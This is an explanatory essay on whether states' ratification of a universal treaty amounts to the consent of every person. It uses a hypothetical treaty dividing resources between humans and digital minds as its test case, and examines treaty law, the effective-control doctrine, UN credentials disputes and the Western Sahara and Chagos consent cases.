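# State consent as a stand-in for individual consent in universal treaties

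## What would a treaty on humanity's share decide, and what is a mandate for it?

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Governments join treaties on behalf of the people they govern, usually by ratification, in which a state formally declares to the other parties that the treaty binds it. Lawyers call a state's agreement to a treaty "state consent". A universal treaty is one that every state, or nearly every state, has joined. Its rules reach almost everyone alive, since almost everyone lives under some government.

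That reach makes it easy to describe a universal treaty as something humanity has agreed to. People use similar language about the United Nations, whose members are states, not individuals. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, as saying in April 2026 that the choice of the next Secretary-General would show whether the organisation "truly represents" more than eight billion people. If every government on earth ratified the same treaty, would every human have agreed to it?

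For most treaties, it matters little whether state consent can stand in for individual consent. A treaty on postal rates does not need the personal agreement of everyone who sends a letter. The question matters more when a treaty would permanently settle something very large for everyone. The test case is a hypothetical treaty that divides the world's resources between humans and digital minds.

### Digital minds and their claims on resources

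A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests that count morally. There may be none yet. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls them "largely hypothetical" for now. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. The Los Angeles Times reported in *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, denies that any present system is conscious, while Anthropic treats the question as open for its own model, Claude.

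Researchers who work on the subject think digital minds are more likely in the longer run. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimates were a 90% probability that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience and a 50% probability that one will exist by 2050. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups and warn that their sample probably leans towards people who find the idea plausible.

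The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom give a reason such minds might matter for a treaty on resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), a draft that became a book chapter the following year, introduces the term super-beneficiary for a being that gains far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human does. The idea descends from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build something like it, and they list nine ways of doing so. Some presuppose a particular theory of well-being, such as designing minds with more intense pleasures or with desires that take very few resources to satisfy. Three others depend much less on such a theory.

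Copying is first on their list. Software can be copied quickly and exactly, and firms can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost. The number of digital workers could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in several centuries. Competition from them could also push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human needs to survive. People would then depend on transfers just as the number of other claimants was growing rapidly.

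Digital minds may also need fewer resources than humans, since they need no housing or transport and do not fall ill or age. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. In that case, they argue, scarcity would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds. The figures are hypothetical, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post for the research group Arb Research, notes that Shulman and Bostrom support the claim of cheaper digital subsistence with little beyond the expected fall in hardware costs.

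With enough hardware, a digital mind could also plausibly think thousands of times faster than a person, because computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire. If the length of a life is measured in experienced time, such a mind could live thousands of years in one calendar year, and spending more on hardware would buy more of those years.

On a simple utilitarian view, Shulman and Bostrom write, once super-beneficiaries exist we ought to transfer everything to them and let humanity perish if it has no further use, a conclusion many ethical views reject. Their more troubling argument is that widely shared principles also lead to serious problems. For example, governments might introduce a universal basic income because AI has put people out of work. If digital minds have an equal claim to it and multiply fast, equal payments must fall below what a human can live on. If the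 money instead went wherever it did the most good, it would go to the minds that are cheapest to run. Political equality causes a similar problem, because digital voters could soon form an enormous majority and control taxes and property law.

The critic at Arb Research objects that fair treatment does not require equal payments. Many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people call that discrimination, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. This addresses the worry about equal stipends but not the worry about the number of claimants, because a state that owes every claimant a minimum and cannot limit how many there are will run out of money whatever the ratio between the payments.

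The number of digital minds seems likelier than their individual capacity for welfare to put pressure on humanity's share, at least early on. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median estimate that, ten years after the first digital mind, minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare. Their most common answer was zero. But at the median, they also expected all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Shiller estimates hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He counts systems by observable traits such as stable goals and personality, and leaves open whether they feel anything. In *Microsoft AI CEO*, an opinion piece in Mint, Suleyman quotes the philosopher William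 MacAskill's forecast that within a few years of the first artificial beings with moral standing, their collective interests would outweigh those of all humans. Suleyman calls this prospect unacceptable and would prefer never to build such beings, in which case a treaty would have nothing to divide between them and humans.

### How the resources might be divided

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: humans get all resources, super-beneficiaries get all resources, or super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total well-being would rate the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, the split may also be "90+%" as desirable as humans keeping everything, since digital minds would make the world richer by many orders of magnitude. They conclude that it makes sense,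 in advance, to make both extremes less likely and the split more likely, partly as insurance against moral error and partly out of realism about power.

All of this is a thought experiment. The 99.99% figure follows by arithmetic if value rises in proportion to resources. The 90+% figure is a conjecture about human welfare, and the Arb Research critic points out that Shulman and Bostrom never spell out the argument for it. Presumably they rely on diminishing returns, the idea that past some level, more wealth does a person little good.

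Humans could lose very little or a great deal under the split, depending on whether the benefit of extra resources levels off. Let the human population stay constant, and let total resources be *G* times what humans have today. Humans would hold *G* if they kept everything and *G*/10,000 under the split, so *G* must exceed 10,000 before the split leaves them better off than they are now. Let *x* be a person's resources relative to today's. If the benefit levels off quickly, say as 1 − 1/*x*, the split reaches 90% of the value of full ownership once *G* is about 100,000. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of *x*, which never levels off, *G* would have to be about 10<sup>40</sup> to reach the same 90%. The critic adds that Bostrom himself, in an earlier paper, allowed that a rich future might contain ways for humans to reach very high well-being by using a lot of resources.

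Bostrom and Shulman's later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative ideas that they do not endorse outright, repeats the three policies and adds three minimum levels for humans: everyone should have at least a fantastically good life, each person should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and humanity as it now exists should control a significant fraction of resources and wealth, for example 10%. They consider the case for each level weaker than the case for the one before. For eight billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of the 0.01% in the split. The 10% figure is a thousand times what the split allows, and nothing in this literature identifies one correct human share.

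Shulman and Bostrom think that naming a good division is easier than finding an arrangement that stops one side from trampling the other later on, when humans may be few and slow compared with digital minds. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the deal. The 2023 list adds "treaty bots", AI systems that could enforce permanent treaties. It also includes a warning against making too many specific permanent choices early, which is in tension with any treaty meant to last for ever.

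### The share treaty

In the running example, about 195 states ratify the share treaty: the 193 members of the United Nations and its two observer states, the Holy See and Palestine. The treaty reserves a fixed fraction of the world's resources for humans and opens the rest to digital minds. No party may leave, even if a later government regrets the agreement.

No such treaty exists. In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international organisation with a plan for the arrival of digital minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that such beings would by default have no legally protected rights. The common positions states have reached on AI concern other matters. On 6 October 2026, for example, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI and human rights without a vote, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights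 law?*. Such a resolution is not a treaty that states ratify.

A treaty on humanity's share could set a floor, which guarantees humans at least a given share, or a ceiling, which limits them to it. A single fixed share does both. A person asked to agree to one would be accepting protection for people who might otherwise lose everything, but would also be giving up their own and their descendants' claim to anything more.

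Digital minds do not ratify the treaty in this example, and they may not yet exist when it takes effect. Whether the treaty would be fair to them is a serious question, but it is separate from whether humans have authorised it.

### Law, legitimacy and authorisation

Someone who says the world has agreed to the share treaty could mean that it legally binds states, that people have moral reasons to comply with it, or that people have authorised it. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true while another is false.

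Whether the treaty binds states is a legal question that ratification mostly settles. A court would look at what the state did and would not ask each inhabitant whether they consented.

Moral reasons to comply belong to the subject of legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) distinguishes two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, meaning the right to make rules and seek compliance by penalizing noncompliance or rewarding compliance. It is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has that right. A poll in which nine in ten people said the body running the share treaty was entitled to do so would establish its sociological legitimacy, but those people could be wrong, as whole populations have been about their rulers. Below, "legitimacy" alone means the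 normative kind.

On Buchanan and Keohane's account, the right to rule requires that those who run the institution be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. It also requires that those under the rules have "content-independent" reasons to follow them, or at least not to obstruct others who do. Such reasons hold whether or not a person thinks a particular rule is a good one. A club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to follow even one she finds silly. Under a legitimate share treaty, someone convinced that the human share should be twice as large would still have a reason not to sabotage the system.

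Buchanan and Keohane also describe what they call the Pedigree View, which equates legitimacy with legality. On this view, an institution is legitimate if and only if states created it by consent through the recognised legal procedures. Buchanan and Keohane reject this view and propose instead a complex standard that does not rest on state consent alone.

From here on, a mandate means authority to decide for someone that comes from that person's own authorisation. The classic source of this idea is John Locke. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, Locke thought that individuals have political authority before any state exists and transfer it to a government through a social contract. The transfer is valid only if they consent, expressly or tacitly. On this view, one can ask of each person whether he or she ever gave the ruler authority.

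Other philosophers explain legitimate authority without treating it as something people lend. For Immanuel Kant, the test of a law is whether everyone could have consented to it, not whether anyone did. For Joseph Raz, an authority is normally justified when people who follow its directives do better at what they already had reason to do than they would by their own judgement. If a reasonable person could have agreed to the share treaty, and humans would fare better by obeying it than by scrambling for resources on their own, the treaty might be legitimate. It would still have no mandate, because people don't authorise a treaty merely by standing to benefit from it, just as patients don't authorise a surgeon merely by standing to benefit from an operation.

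A government can also have consent but lack legitimacy. Locke thought that a government that suspends the natural law loses its legitimacy even if people consented to it. Similarly, a population could freely authorise a share treaty that committed some grave wrong, perhaps against digital minds, and their authorisation would not make it right.

Even if consent can be tacit, as Locke allows, people who go on living in a country that has ratified the treaty have not clearly accepted it by staying. The usual objection is that staying shows little unless leaving is a real option. This objection is much stronger for a universal treaty, because every country a dissenter could move to has also ratified it. John Rawls, reading Locke, distinguishes the consent that founds a political authority from the consent by which people go on judging its performance. Under a treaty without exit, that continuing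 judgement has no effect, however many people come to think the fraction was wrong.

### From person to government, and from government to treaty

Individuals do not ratify treaties, so ratification can give the share treaty a mandate from a particular woman only if two conditions hold. She must have authorised her government to decide matters of this kind for her, and the government must have used that authority, in her name and within its limits, when it ratified.

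Both links must hold for the same person. Suppose someone lives under rulers she never chose and cannot remove. Her state's ratification may be as legally valid as any other, but if she never gave those rulers authority to decide for her, the link from person to government is missing. Another person votes freely in every election, and her government ratifies a treaty that no party mentioned during the campaign. She has authorised her government to do many things, but it is uncertain whether they include permanently dividing the world's resources. A third person's government has a clear popular instruction to refuse the treaty but ratifies it under threat from a stronger state. In this case, the problem is in the link from government to treaty.

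These cases also show why counting ratifications can mislead. There are about 195 states, but a mandate from every human being needs more than eight billion authorisations. If one government lacks the authority to consent for its people, its ratification doesn't supply authorisation from any of them, whether they number ten thousand or a billion. The treaty could still be valid in law, and perhaps legitimate, even though the claim that every human had agreed to it would be false.

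Treaty law deals mainly with the link from government to treaty, by setting out who may act for a state. Whether a government was elected bears on the link from person to government. Each link needs its own test, because a government can have an unquestioned legal right to ratify a treaty without being authorised by the people it governs.

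## When does the law treat a government's consent as its people's?

Most treaties bind the whole state, including every later government, if the right official agreed in the right form. How the official came to power rarely matters, and nobody has to ask the inhabitants. The main exceptions concern peoples under foreign or colonial rule, and judges have recently worked out what those peoples' own consent would require.

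### Who speaks for a state

States set out the rules for making treaties in a 1969 treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. It came into force in 1980 and has 119 parties, according to a register entry. The United States and France are not among them, but courts treat most of the Convention's main rules as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states because they follow it as a matter of obligation. Pavel (2025) writes in *The ethics of state consent to international law* that the Convention gives state consent "quasi-constitutional" status.

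Under Article 7, a person can represent a state by producing "full powers", a document in which the competent authority names him or her for the purpose. The head of state, the head of government and the foreign minister do not need this document and may perform every act involved in concluding a treaty. Without it, an ambassador may only settle the text of a treaty with the host country, and a delegate to an international organisation may only settle a text there. If someone without authority signs, the signature has no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirms it.

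Article 7 sets no condition on how a head of state took office. A hereditary monarch, an elected president and a general who took power in a coup all have the same power to commit their countries to a treaty.

Articles 11 to 15 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties list the ways a state can consent: signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession, or any other means the states agree on. A signature binds the state only if the treaty or the negotiators give it that effect. Large treaties normally require ratification as well, so that governments have time to seek approval at home. A state that has not signed usually joins by accession. Consent normally takes effect when the state deposits its document with the treaty's official keeper, often the UN Secretary-General.

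The share treaty would go through the same steps. The states at the conference would adopt the text by a two-thirds vote unless they chose another rule. Delegates would sign, each government would follow its own domestic procedure, and a president or foreign minister would send the ratification. In the meantime, Article 18 would forbid the signatories to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Pavel notes that these steps give each state several chances to refuse, because the officials who negotiate a treaty and those who ratify it may see the national interest differently. The United States, for example, helped negotiate the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court but did not ratify it. A country where one person controls every office may have only one such chance.

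### Why a state can rarely take its consent back

Article 26 obliges the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars a state from using its own law as an excuse for failing to do so. If a parliament repeals the statute that put the treaty into effect at home, the state still owes the other parties performance.

A state might object that its president had no constitutional power to ratify a treaty. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this objection only if the ratification was a "manifest" violation of a domestic rule of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would have been obvious to any other state acting normally and in good faith.

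The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, showed in *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002) how hard it is for a state to prove that its leader's signature was invalid under domestic law and so not binding. In 1975 Nigeria's military head of state, Yakubu Gowon, signed a declaration on the maritime boundary with Cameroon. Nigeria later argued that its constitution had required the approval of the Supreme Military Council, which never gave it. The court held the declaration binding. It reasoned that heads of state can commit their countries by virtue of their office, and that a limit on that power is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it. It also found that states have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutional affairs.

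Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a government instructs its envoy not to accept a certain clause and the envoy accepts it anyway, the consent stands unless the government told the other negotiators about the limit beforehand.

Coercion is a much stronger ground for invalidating consent. Under Article 51, consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by threatening the state's representative personally. The standard example is Emil Hácha, the Czechoslovak president whom Hitler and Göring bullied through the night in March 1939 until he signed his country over to Germany. Article 52 voids a treaty procured by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. At the conference that drafted the Convention, many developing countries wanted this to cover economic and political pressure too. They obtained a separate declaration condemning such pressure,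 but the article mentions only force. If a powerful state threatened to bomb a country that refused the share treaty, the country's ratification would be void, but a threat to cut off its trade would probably leave the ratification standing.

Articles 51 and 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties protect a state and its officials against outsiders or personal threats, but neither covers a government that rules its own population by fear. This omission matters because Article 42 allows challenges to a treaty's validity, or to a state's consent to it, only on grounds in the Convention. The absence of an election is not one of those grounds, which include error, fraud, corruption and coercion. Article 53 also voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on slavery from which states may not depart even by agreement.

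Regime change does not release a state from its treaties either. Under Article 62, a fundamental change of circumstances can justify withdrawal only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Hungary tried this argument after communism fell, in a dispute over dams on the Danube, and the ICJ rejected it in 1997. A democracy that inherited the share treaty from a dictatorship would have little hope of leaving on this ground, especially since the parties would have foreseen the arrival of digital minds. Under Article 54, the parties could still end even a permanent treaty at any time, but only if they all agreed.

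Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-member state without that state's consent. The non-member must accept an obligation expressly and in writing (Article 35), but the Convention presumes its assent to a right "so long as the contrary is not indicated" (Article 36). A treaty could therefore give a non-member a share of a fund without asking it, but could not make it pay into the fund without its written acceptance. Under Article 37, the parties can revoke or change such an obligation only with the non-member's consent, unless they had agreed otherwise, but they can generally take back a right unless they meant it to be irrevocable. A treaty's rules can still bind non-members by becoming customary law, and Pavel points to growing exceptions, such as the Security Council's power to refer suspects from non-member states to the International Criminal Court.

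### Effective control

Lawyers have long used effective control as a rule of thumb for deciding which of several claimants is a country's government. Under this rule, whoever actually governs the territory may act for the state. The classic authority is a case that arose from a coup in Costa Rica.

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army and navy to overthrow President Alfredo González. He called an election, received about 61,000 votes against 259 for another candidate, and replaced the constitution of 1871. He left for Europe in August 1919, and his government fell the next month. In 1920 the restored government passed a law cancelling his regime's contracts with private parties and some of its banknotes. Britain objected on behalf of the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in those notes, and of an oil company whose concession covered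 half the country. The two governments chose William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States, as sole arbitrator.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's government had violated the 1871 constitution and so could not bind the country. In his award, *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923), Taft answered that under that rule no revolution could create a new government, since revolutions break the old constitution. His test was whether the regime had in fact established itself, without a rival government, and was carrying out the normal functions of government. Under Tinoco, courts had sat, Congress had legislated, and there had been no revolutionary disorder for two years.

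Costa Rica also pointed out that Britain had never recognised Tinoco. Twenty governments had, but the United States had refused because he came to power illegally, and Britain, France and Italy had followed its lead. Taft accepted that non-recognition is normally evidence that a regime lacks control, but thought it lost much of its weight when governments withheld recognition because they disapproved of a regime's origins. Nor was he persuaded by a 1907 treaty in which the Central American republics had promised not to recognise coup governments until free elections were held, because he thought an agreement among five states could not change the general rule.

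Taft relied on the people's "acquiescence", and noted that even the committee that later condemned Tinoco admitted that the country had applauded his election. But Costa Rica argued that nobody could have removed Tinoco by ballot or organised armed resistance inside the country. Taft replied that it did not matter why Tinoco could govern peacefully. Acquiescence in this sense requires little more than the absence of effective opposition, whether people are content or afraid.

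Britain persuaded Taft that Tinoco, though a usurper, could bind Costa Rica, but it lost most of the money it claimed. Taft found that the bank knew its $200,000 was going to Tinoco and his brother personally as they prepared to flee. The oil concession failed because it included tax exemptions, which only the full Congress could grant under Tinoco's own 1917 constitution. A foreign company therefore still had to show that Tinoco had followed his own rules.

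The case concerned contracts and banknotes, so it did not directly test a treaty. But Taft quoted the American scholar Edwin Borchard's view that treaties made by such a government generally bind the state, and that the government may even give away national territory. If a regime like Tinoco's had ratified the share treaty, its democratic successor would have inherited the obligation.

### Who sits for Myanmar and Afghanistan

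Practice at the United Nations follows this rule less closely. Each year the General Assembly appoints a Credentials Committee of nine states to check delegations' papers, then acts on the committee's report. When two rivals claim a country's seat, the committee often postpones the decision, and the sitting ambassador stays.

Afghanistan was an early example. The Taliban governed most of the country from 1996 to 2001, but the UN left the seat with the government they had overthrown, led by Burhanuddin Rabbani. After the Taliban returned to power in August 2021, they nominated Suhail Shaheen as ambassador to replace Ghulam Isaczai, the fallen government's appointee. According to TRT World's *Afghanistan, Myanmar won't be let into UN for now*, the UN's Credentials Committee deferred both this dispute and the one over Myanmar that December. It kept deferring the Afghan decision in later years.

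Myanmar's military seized power from Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government in February 2021. The country's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, asked the General Assembly for the "strongest possible action" against the coup, and the new authorities dismissed him the next day. He has refused to leave ever since. But neither he nor Isaczai spoke at the Assembly's main debate in September 2021, and diplomats quoted in TRT World's *Afghanistan voiceless as annual UNGA summit wraps* suggested that the United States, China and Russia had arranged this.

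The dispute intensified in 2026, after Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup, retired as head of the armed forces and became civilian president in April. In September his foreign ministry called the ambassador's status "merely a temporary arrangement" that the committee's annual deferrals had prolonged, according to Arab News' *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision*. That year's committee included China and Russia, both allies of his government, and the United States, which has sanctioned dozens of its leaders.

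DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) reported on 3 December that the ambassador had kept his seat. DVB's Burmese-language report adds that the committee agreed unanimously, without a vote, in a document dated 18 November. In a statement carried by Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), 191 civil society organisations welcomed the decision and described it as reflecting the will of Myanmar's peoples.

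That is the campaigners' interpretation, but the committee's practice suggests a more cautious one. Leaving the previous envoy in place helped an elected government in Myanmar, but between 1996 and 2001 it helped a government that TRT World describes as dominated by warlords. Diplomats may prefer not to decide. The practice also does not extend to every coup. Mamady Doumbouya took power in Guinea by force in 2021 and addressed the General Assembly as Guinea's head of state in 2023.

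A UN seat also does not settle who can ratify a treaty. As a delegate, Kyaw Moe Tun could help adopt the text of the share treaty in the Assembly, but under Article 7 he would need full powers to ratify it, and two rival governments would claim the right to issue them. UN bodies have dealt with Myanmar in different ways. TRT World's *UN again blocks Myanmar military from taking UN seat* reported that in 2022 the ambassador sat in the General Assembly while the country's place at the Human Rights Council was empty. That year, the ICJ heard representatives of the military government in the case The Gambia had brought under the Genocide Convention. Burma Campaign UK reports that on 19 November 2026 the court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya through its military's operations in 2016 and 2017, a finding against the state regardless of which government represents it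 at the UN.

### Is there a right to democratic government?

In 1992 the American lawyer Thomas Franck argued in *The Emerging Right to Democratic Governance* that effective control was giving way to a more demanding standard. He claimed that governments increasingly accepted that their standing depended on the consent of the governed, and that the international community would come to define and protect democracy as an entitlement. He drew on three bodies of law: self-determination, freedom of expression, and the newer practice of monitoring elections. By his count, more than 110 states were legally committed by late 1991 to open, multiparty elections by secret ballot.

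He also had the recent example of Haiti, where soldiers had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991. The Organization of American States and the UN General Assembly both condemned the coup and demanded Aristide's return, and in 1994 the Security Council authorised the use of force to restore him.

Franck called the right to democratic governance "emerging", and in 2026 it is still emerging at best. Regional organisations often suspend members after coups, and Myanmar's junta has failed for more than five years to take the country's seat at the United Nations. But under the Vienna Convention, suspending a government's delegates does not invalidate its ratifications. If states had come to believe that a government without an electoral mandate could not bind its country, there should by now be a series of treaties declared invalid for that reason, and there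 is no such series.

### How far national law brings citizens in

International law leaves it to each country to decide whether anyone besides the executive must approve a treaty. Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg surveyed 101 legal systems in *International Law in National Legal Systems* (2015) and found that most now require parliamentary approval for at least some kinds of treaty. This requirement is often weaker than it sounds, because it may not cover the agreement in question or may not involve a vote.

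| Country | What must happen before ratification |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The government lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days; no vote is necessary, though the Commons can block ratification by repeated resolutions |
| United States | Two thirds of the senators present must approve a "treaty" in the constitutional sense; other agreements take other routes |
| France | Parliament must pass a law for listed classes, including peace and trade treaties and those that commit public money |
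| Switzerland | Parliament approves important treaties; 50,000 citizens can force a popular vote on some, and joining certain organisations always requires one |

US presidents have largely bypassed the Senate procedure by using executive agreements. Some of these rest on an act of Congress or an earlier treaty, others only on the president's own powers. *Treaties and Other International Agreements*, a 2001 study by the Congressional Research Service for the Senate, lists 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements from the country's first fifty years under the constitution. For 1939 to 1989 it lists 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, or nearly 17 agreements for every treaty. The difference matters in US law but not in international law, since the Vienna Convention covers any written agreement between states "whatever its particular designation".

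Referendums involve citizens most directly, but they are rare. When the European Union's 27 members ratified the Lisbon Treaty, only Ireland held one. Irish voters rejected the treaty in 2008 and accepted it in a second vote in 2009, after the other governments offered assurances. In 2016 Dutch voters rejected the EU's association agreement with Ukraine by 61% to 38%, on a turnout of 32%. That referendum was advisory, and the Netherlands ratified the agreement in 2017 after EU leaders adopted a text clarifying what it did not promise.

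Switzerland goes furthest in letting citizens vote on treaties. They rejected joining the United Nations by a large majority in 1986, then approved it with 54.6% of the vote in 2002. The Swiss constitution also allows 50,000 citizens to demand a vote on any treaty with no time limit and no exit, such as the share treaty. France has a narrower rule. Under Article 53 of its constitution, it cannot validly cede, exchange or add territory without the consent of the population concerned.

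Few peoples have comparable rights, and other states do not have to check whether a government respected them. If French or Swiss officials skipped a required popular vote, their country could try to invoke Article 46, but it would succeed only if the breach was obvious to other states.

### Western Sahara: when a people must consent

In some cases judges have refused to let a government consent on behalf of the people in a territory it controls. The most developed of these cases concerns Western Sahara, which Spain ruled until 1976. The UN classes it as a non-self-governing territory, meaning one whose people have not yet chosen their political status. In a 1975 advisory opinion the ICJ found no ties of territorial sovereignty between Morocco and Western Sahara that would affect its people's right to decide their own future. Morocco still took most of the territory, and many of its people,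 the Sahrawi, fled to camps near Tindouf in Algeria. A referendum promised under the 1991 ceasefire has never taken place. The Polisario Front, a liberation movement that the UN treats as a party to the negotiations, claims to represent the Sahrawi.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's trade agreements with Morocco could not apply to Western Sahara without its people's consent, and in 2018 it found that the EU's fishing agreement with Morocco did not cover the waters off the territory. In the 2016 case the judges treated the people of Western Sahara as a third party, and so applied the Vienna Convention's principle on states outside a treaty to a people without a recognised state. The EU and Morocco then negotiated new terms that expressly extended tariff preferences and fishing rights to the territory. Before concluding them, EU officials consulted local politicians, businesses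 and associations, and reported broad support. Polisario sued and won at first instance in 2021.

On 4 October 2024 the Court of Justice dismissed the EU institutions' appeals, mainly because officials had asked the wrong group. They had consulted the "populations concerned", meaning the current inhabitants of Western Sahara. Many of these are settlers from Morocco and their families, while a large part of the Sahrawi people lives in exile. The right of self-determination belongs to the Sahrawi people, so the inhabitants' approval could not replace theirs.

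The court disagreed, however, with the lower court on how a people can consent. The lower court had reasoned that the agreements imposed obligations on the Sahrawi by giving Moroccan authorities powers in their territory, so that they had to consent expressly, as a third state must under Article 35. The Court of Justice found that the agreements created no obligations for the people itself. Consent could therefore be implicit, and judges could even presume it, on certain conditions:

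- The agreement must not impose any obligation on the people.
- The people itself must receive a specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit, in proportion to the exploitation of the territory's natural resources. Benefits to the present inhabitants are not necessarily enough.
- There must be guarantees that the exploitation is sustainable, so that fish stocks, for example, can recover.
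- The agreement must include a regular way of checking that the benefit really arrives.

The trade and fishing agreements failed this test. In a separate judgment the same day, the court ruled that melons and tomatoes from the territory must carry labels naming Western Sahara alone as their origin.

Presumed consent is a weak stand-in for authorisation. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention, a third state can defeat the presumption by objecting. The Court of Justice held that Polisario's opposition would not be enough by itself to defeat a presumption based on benefits, and that the people's legitimate representatives would have to show that the benefits did not meet the conditions. A people without a state therefore has less power to refuse a benefit than a state does. The practical argument for this is that exiles and a divided leadership may be unable to answer formally and could otherwise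 lose income from their own resources. But the test establishes only that the people benefited, not that they authorised the deal.

The fishing arrangements had already expired in 2023, but the court allowed the trade agreement to stay in effect for twelve months. On 3 October 2025, one day before the deadline, the EU and Morocco signed a new trade agreement and began to apply it provisionally. It restores the tariff preferences and provides for labels naming the Moroccan administrative regions, such as Dakhla-Oued Ed-Dahab. The EU also promised to fund water, energy and other projects in the territory and aid to the refugee camps, in an attempt to satisfy the benefit test. Polisario rejected the deal. In November 2025 an attempt in the European Parliament to stop the new labelling rules fell one vote short of the required majority.

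Diplomacy also moved in Morocco's favour on 31 October 2025, when the UN Security Council backed negotiations based on Morocco's plan for Western Sahara's autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty, while repeating that a solution should provide for the self-determination of the territory's people. The court's test remains the clearest judicial statement of what consent by a people involves, but so far it has done more to change the terms of the agreements than to give the Sahrawi a decision over them.

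### Chagos: which people must consent?

The Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, raise the question of who counts as the people. Britain separated them from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and by 1973 had removed the roughly 1,500 to 2,000 inhabitants to make way for an American military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. The ICJ advised in 2019 that the separation was unlawful because it did not rest on the free and genuine will of the people concerned, by which the judges meant the people of the whole colony of Mauritius.

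In May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty that would transfer sovereignty over the Chagos Islands to Mauritius and let Britain keep running the base on Diego Garcia for 99 years, at an average cost of about £101 million a year. Mauritius could resettle the other islands, and Britain would pay £40 million into a trust fund for the islanders, known as Chagossians. Many Chagossians, particularly in Britain, objected that the two governments had negotiated their homeland's future without their consent. Two Chagossian women obtained a court order that delayed the signing for a few hours. In December 2025 the UN committee that monitors racial discrimination urged both states not to ratify the treaty. Other Chagossians, including a long-established group in Mauritius, supported it.

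The treaty was still not in force in early 2026. President Trump attacked it that January, though his administration had earlier welcomed it, and British ministers postponed a House of Lords debate on the legislation they needed before ratifying it.

Mauritius can speak for the Chagossians, much as any state speaks for a minority, if the relevant people is everyone in the former colony. But if the Chagossians are a people of their own, no one has asked for their consent. The ICJ's approach corrected one wrong that Britain committed in 1965, but it left the Chagossians dependent on a government they did not choose and many of them do not trust.

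### A people's right to its resources

The two main human rights treaties of 1966, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, begin with the same article. Common Article 1 gives all peoples the right of self-determination and the right to "freely dispose of their natural wealth and resources", subject to obligations arising from international economic cooperation and international law. It also provides that "in no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence". More than 170 states are party to each covenant.

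Of all the rules discussed so far, this bears most directly on the share treaty. The subsistence clause has no exception for a government's consent, so a ratification should not be able to waive it. The right to dispose of resources is harder to use because it belongs to "peoples". A people normally acts through its state, so a government can present its own ratification as an exercise of the right. Individuals cannot easily contest this. The Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the civil and political covenant, held in a case brought by the Lubicon Lake Cree against Canada that an individual cannot claim to be a victim of a violation of Article 1.

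It is also unclear whether humanity counts as a people. Samantha Besson and José Luis Martí, in *From Equal State Consent to Equal Public Participation in International Organizations*, define a people as a political community formed by public institutions, and conclude that no global people exists yet because there is no global institution to form one. On that view, common Article 1 protects each people's claim to its own resources, and nobody holds a corresponding right on behalf of all humans.

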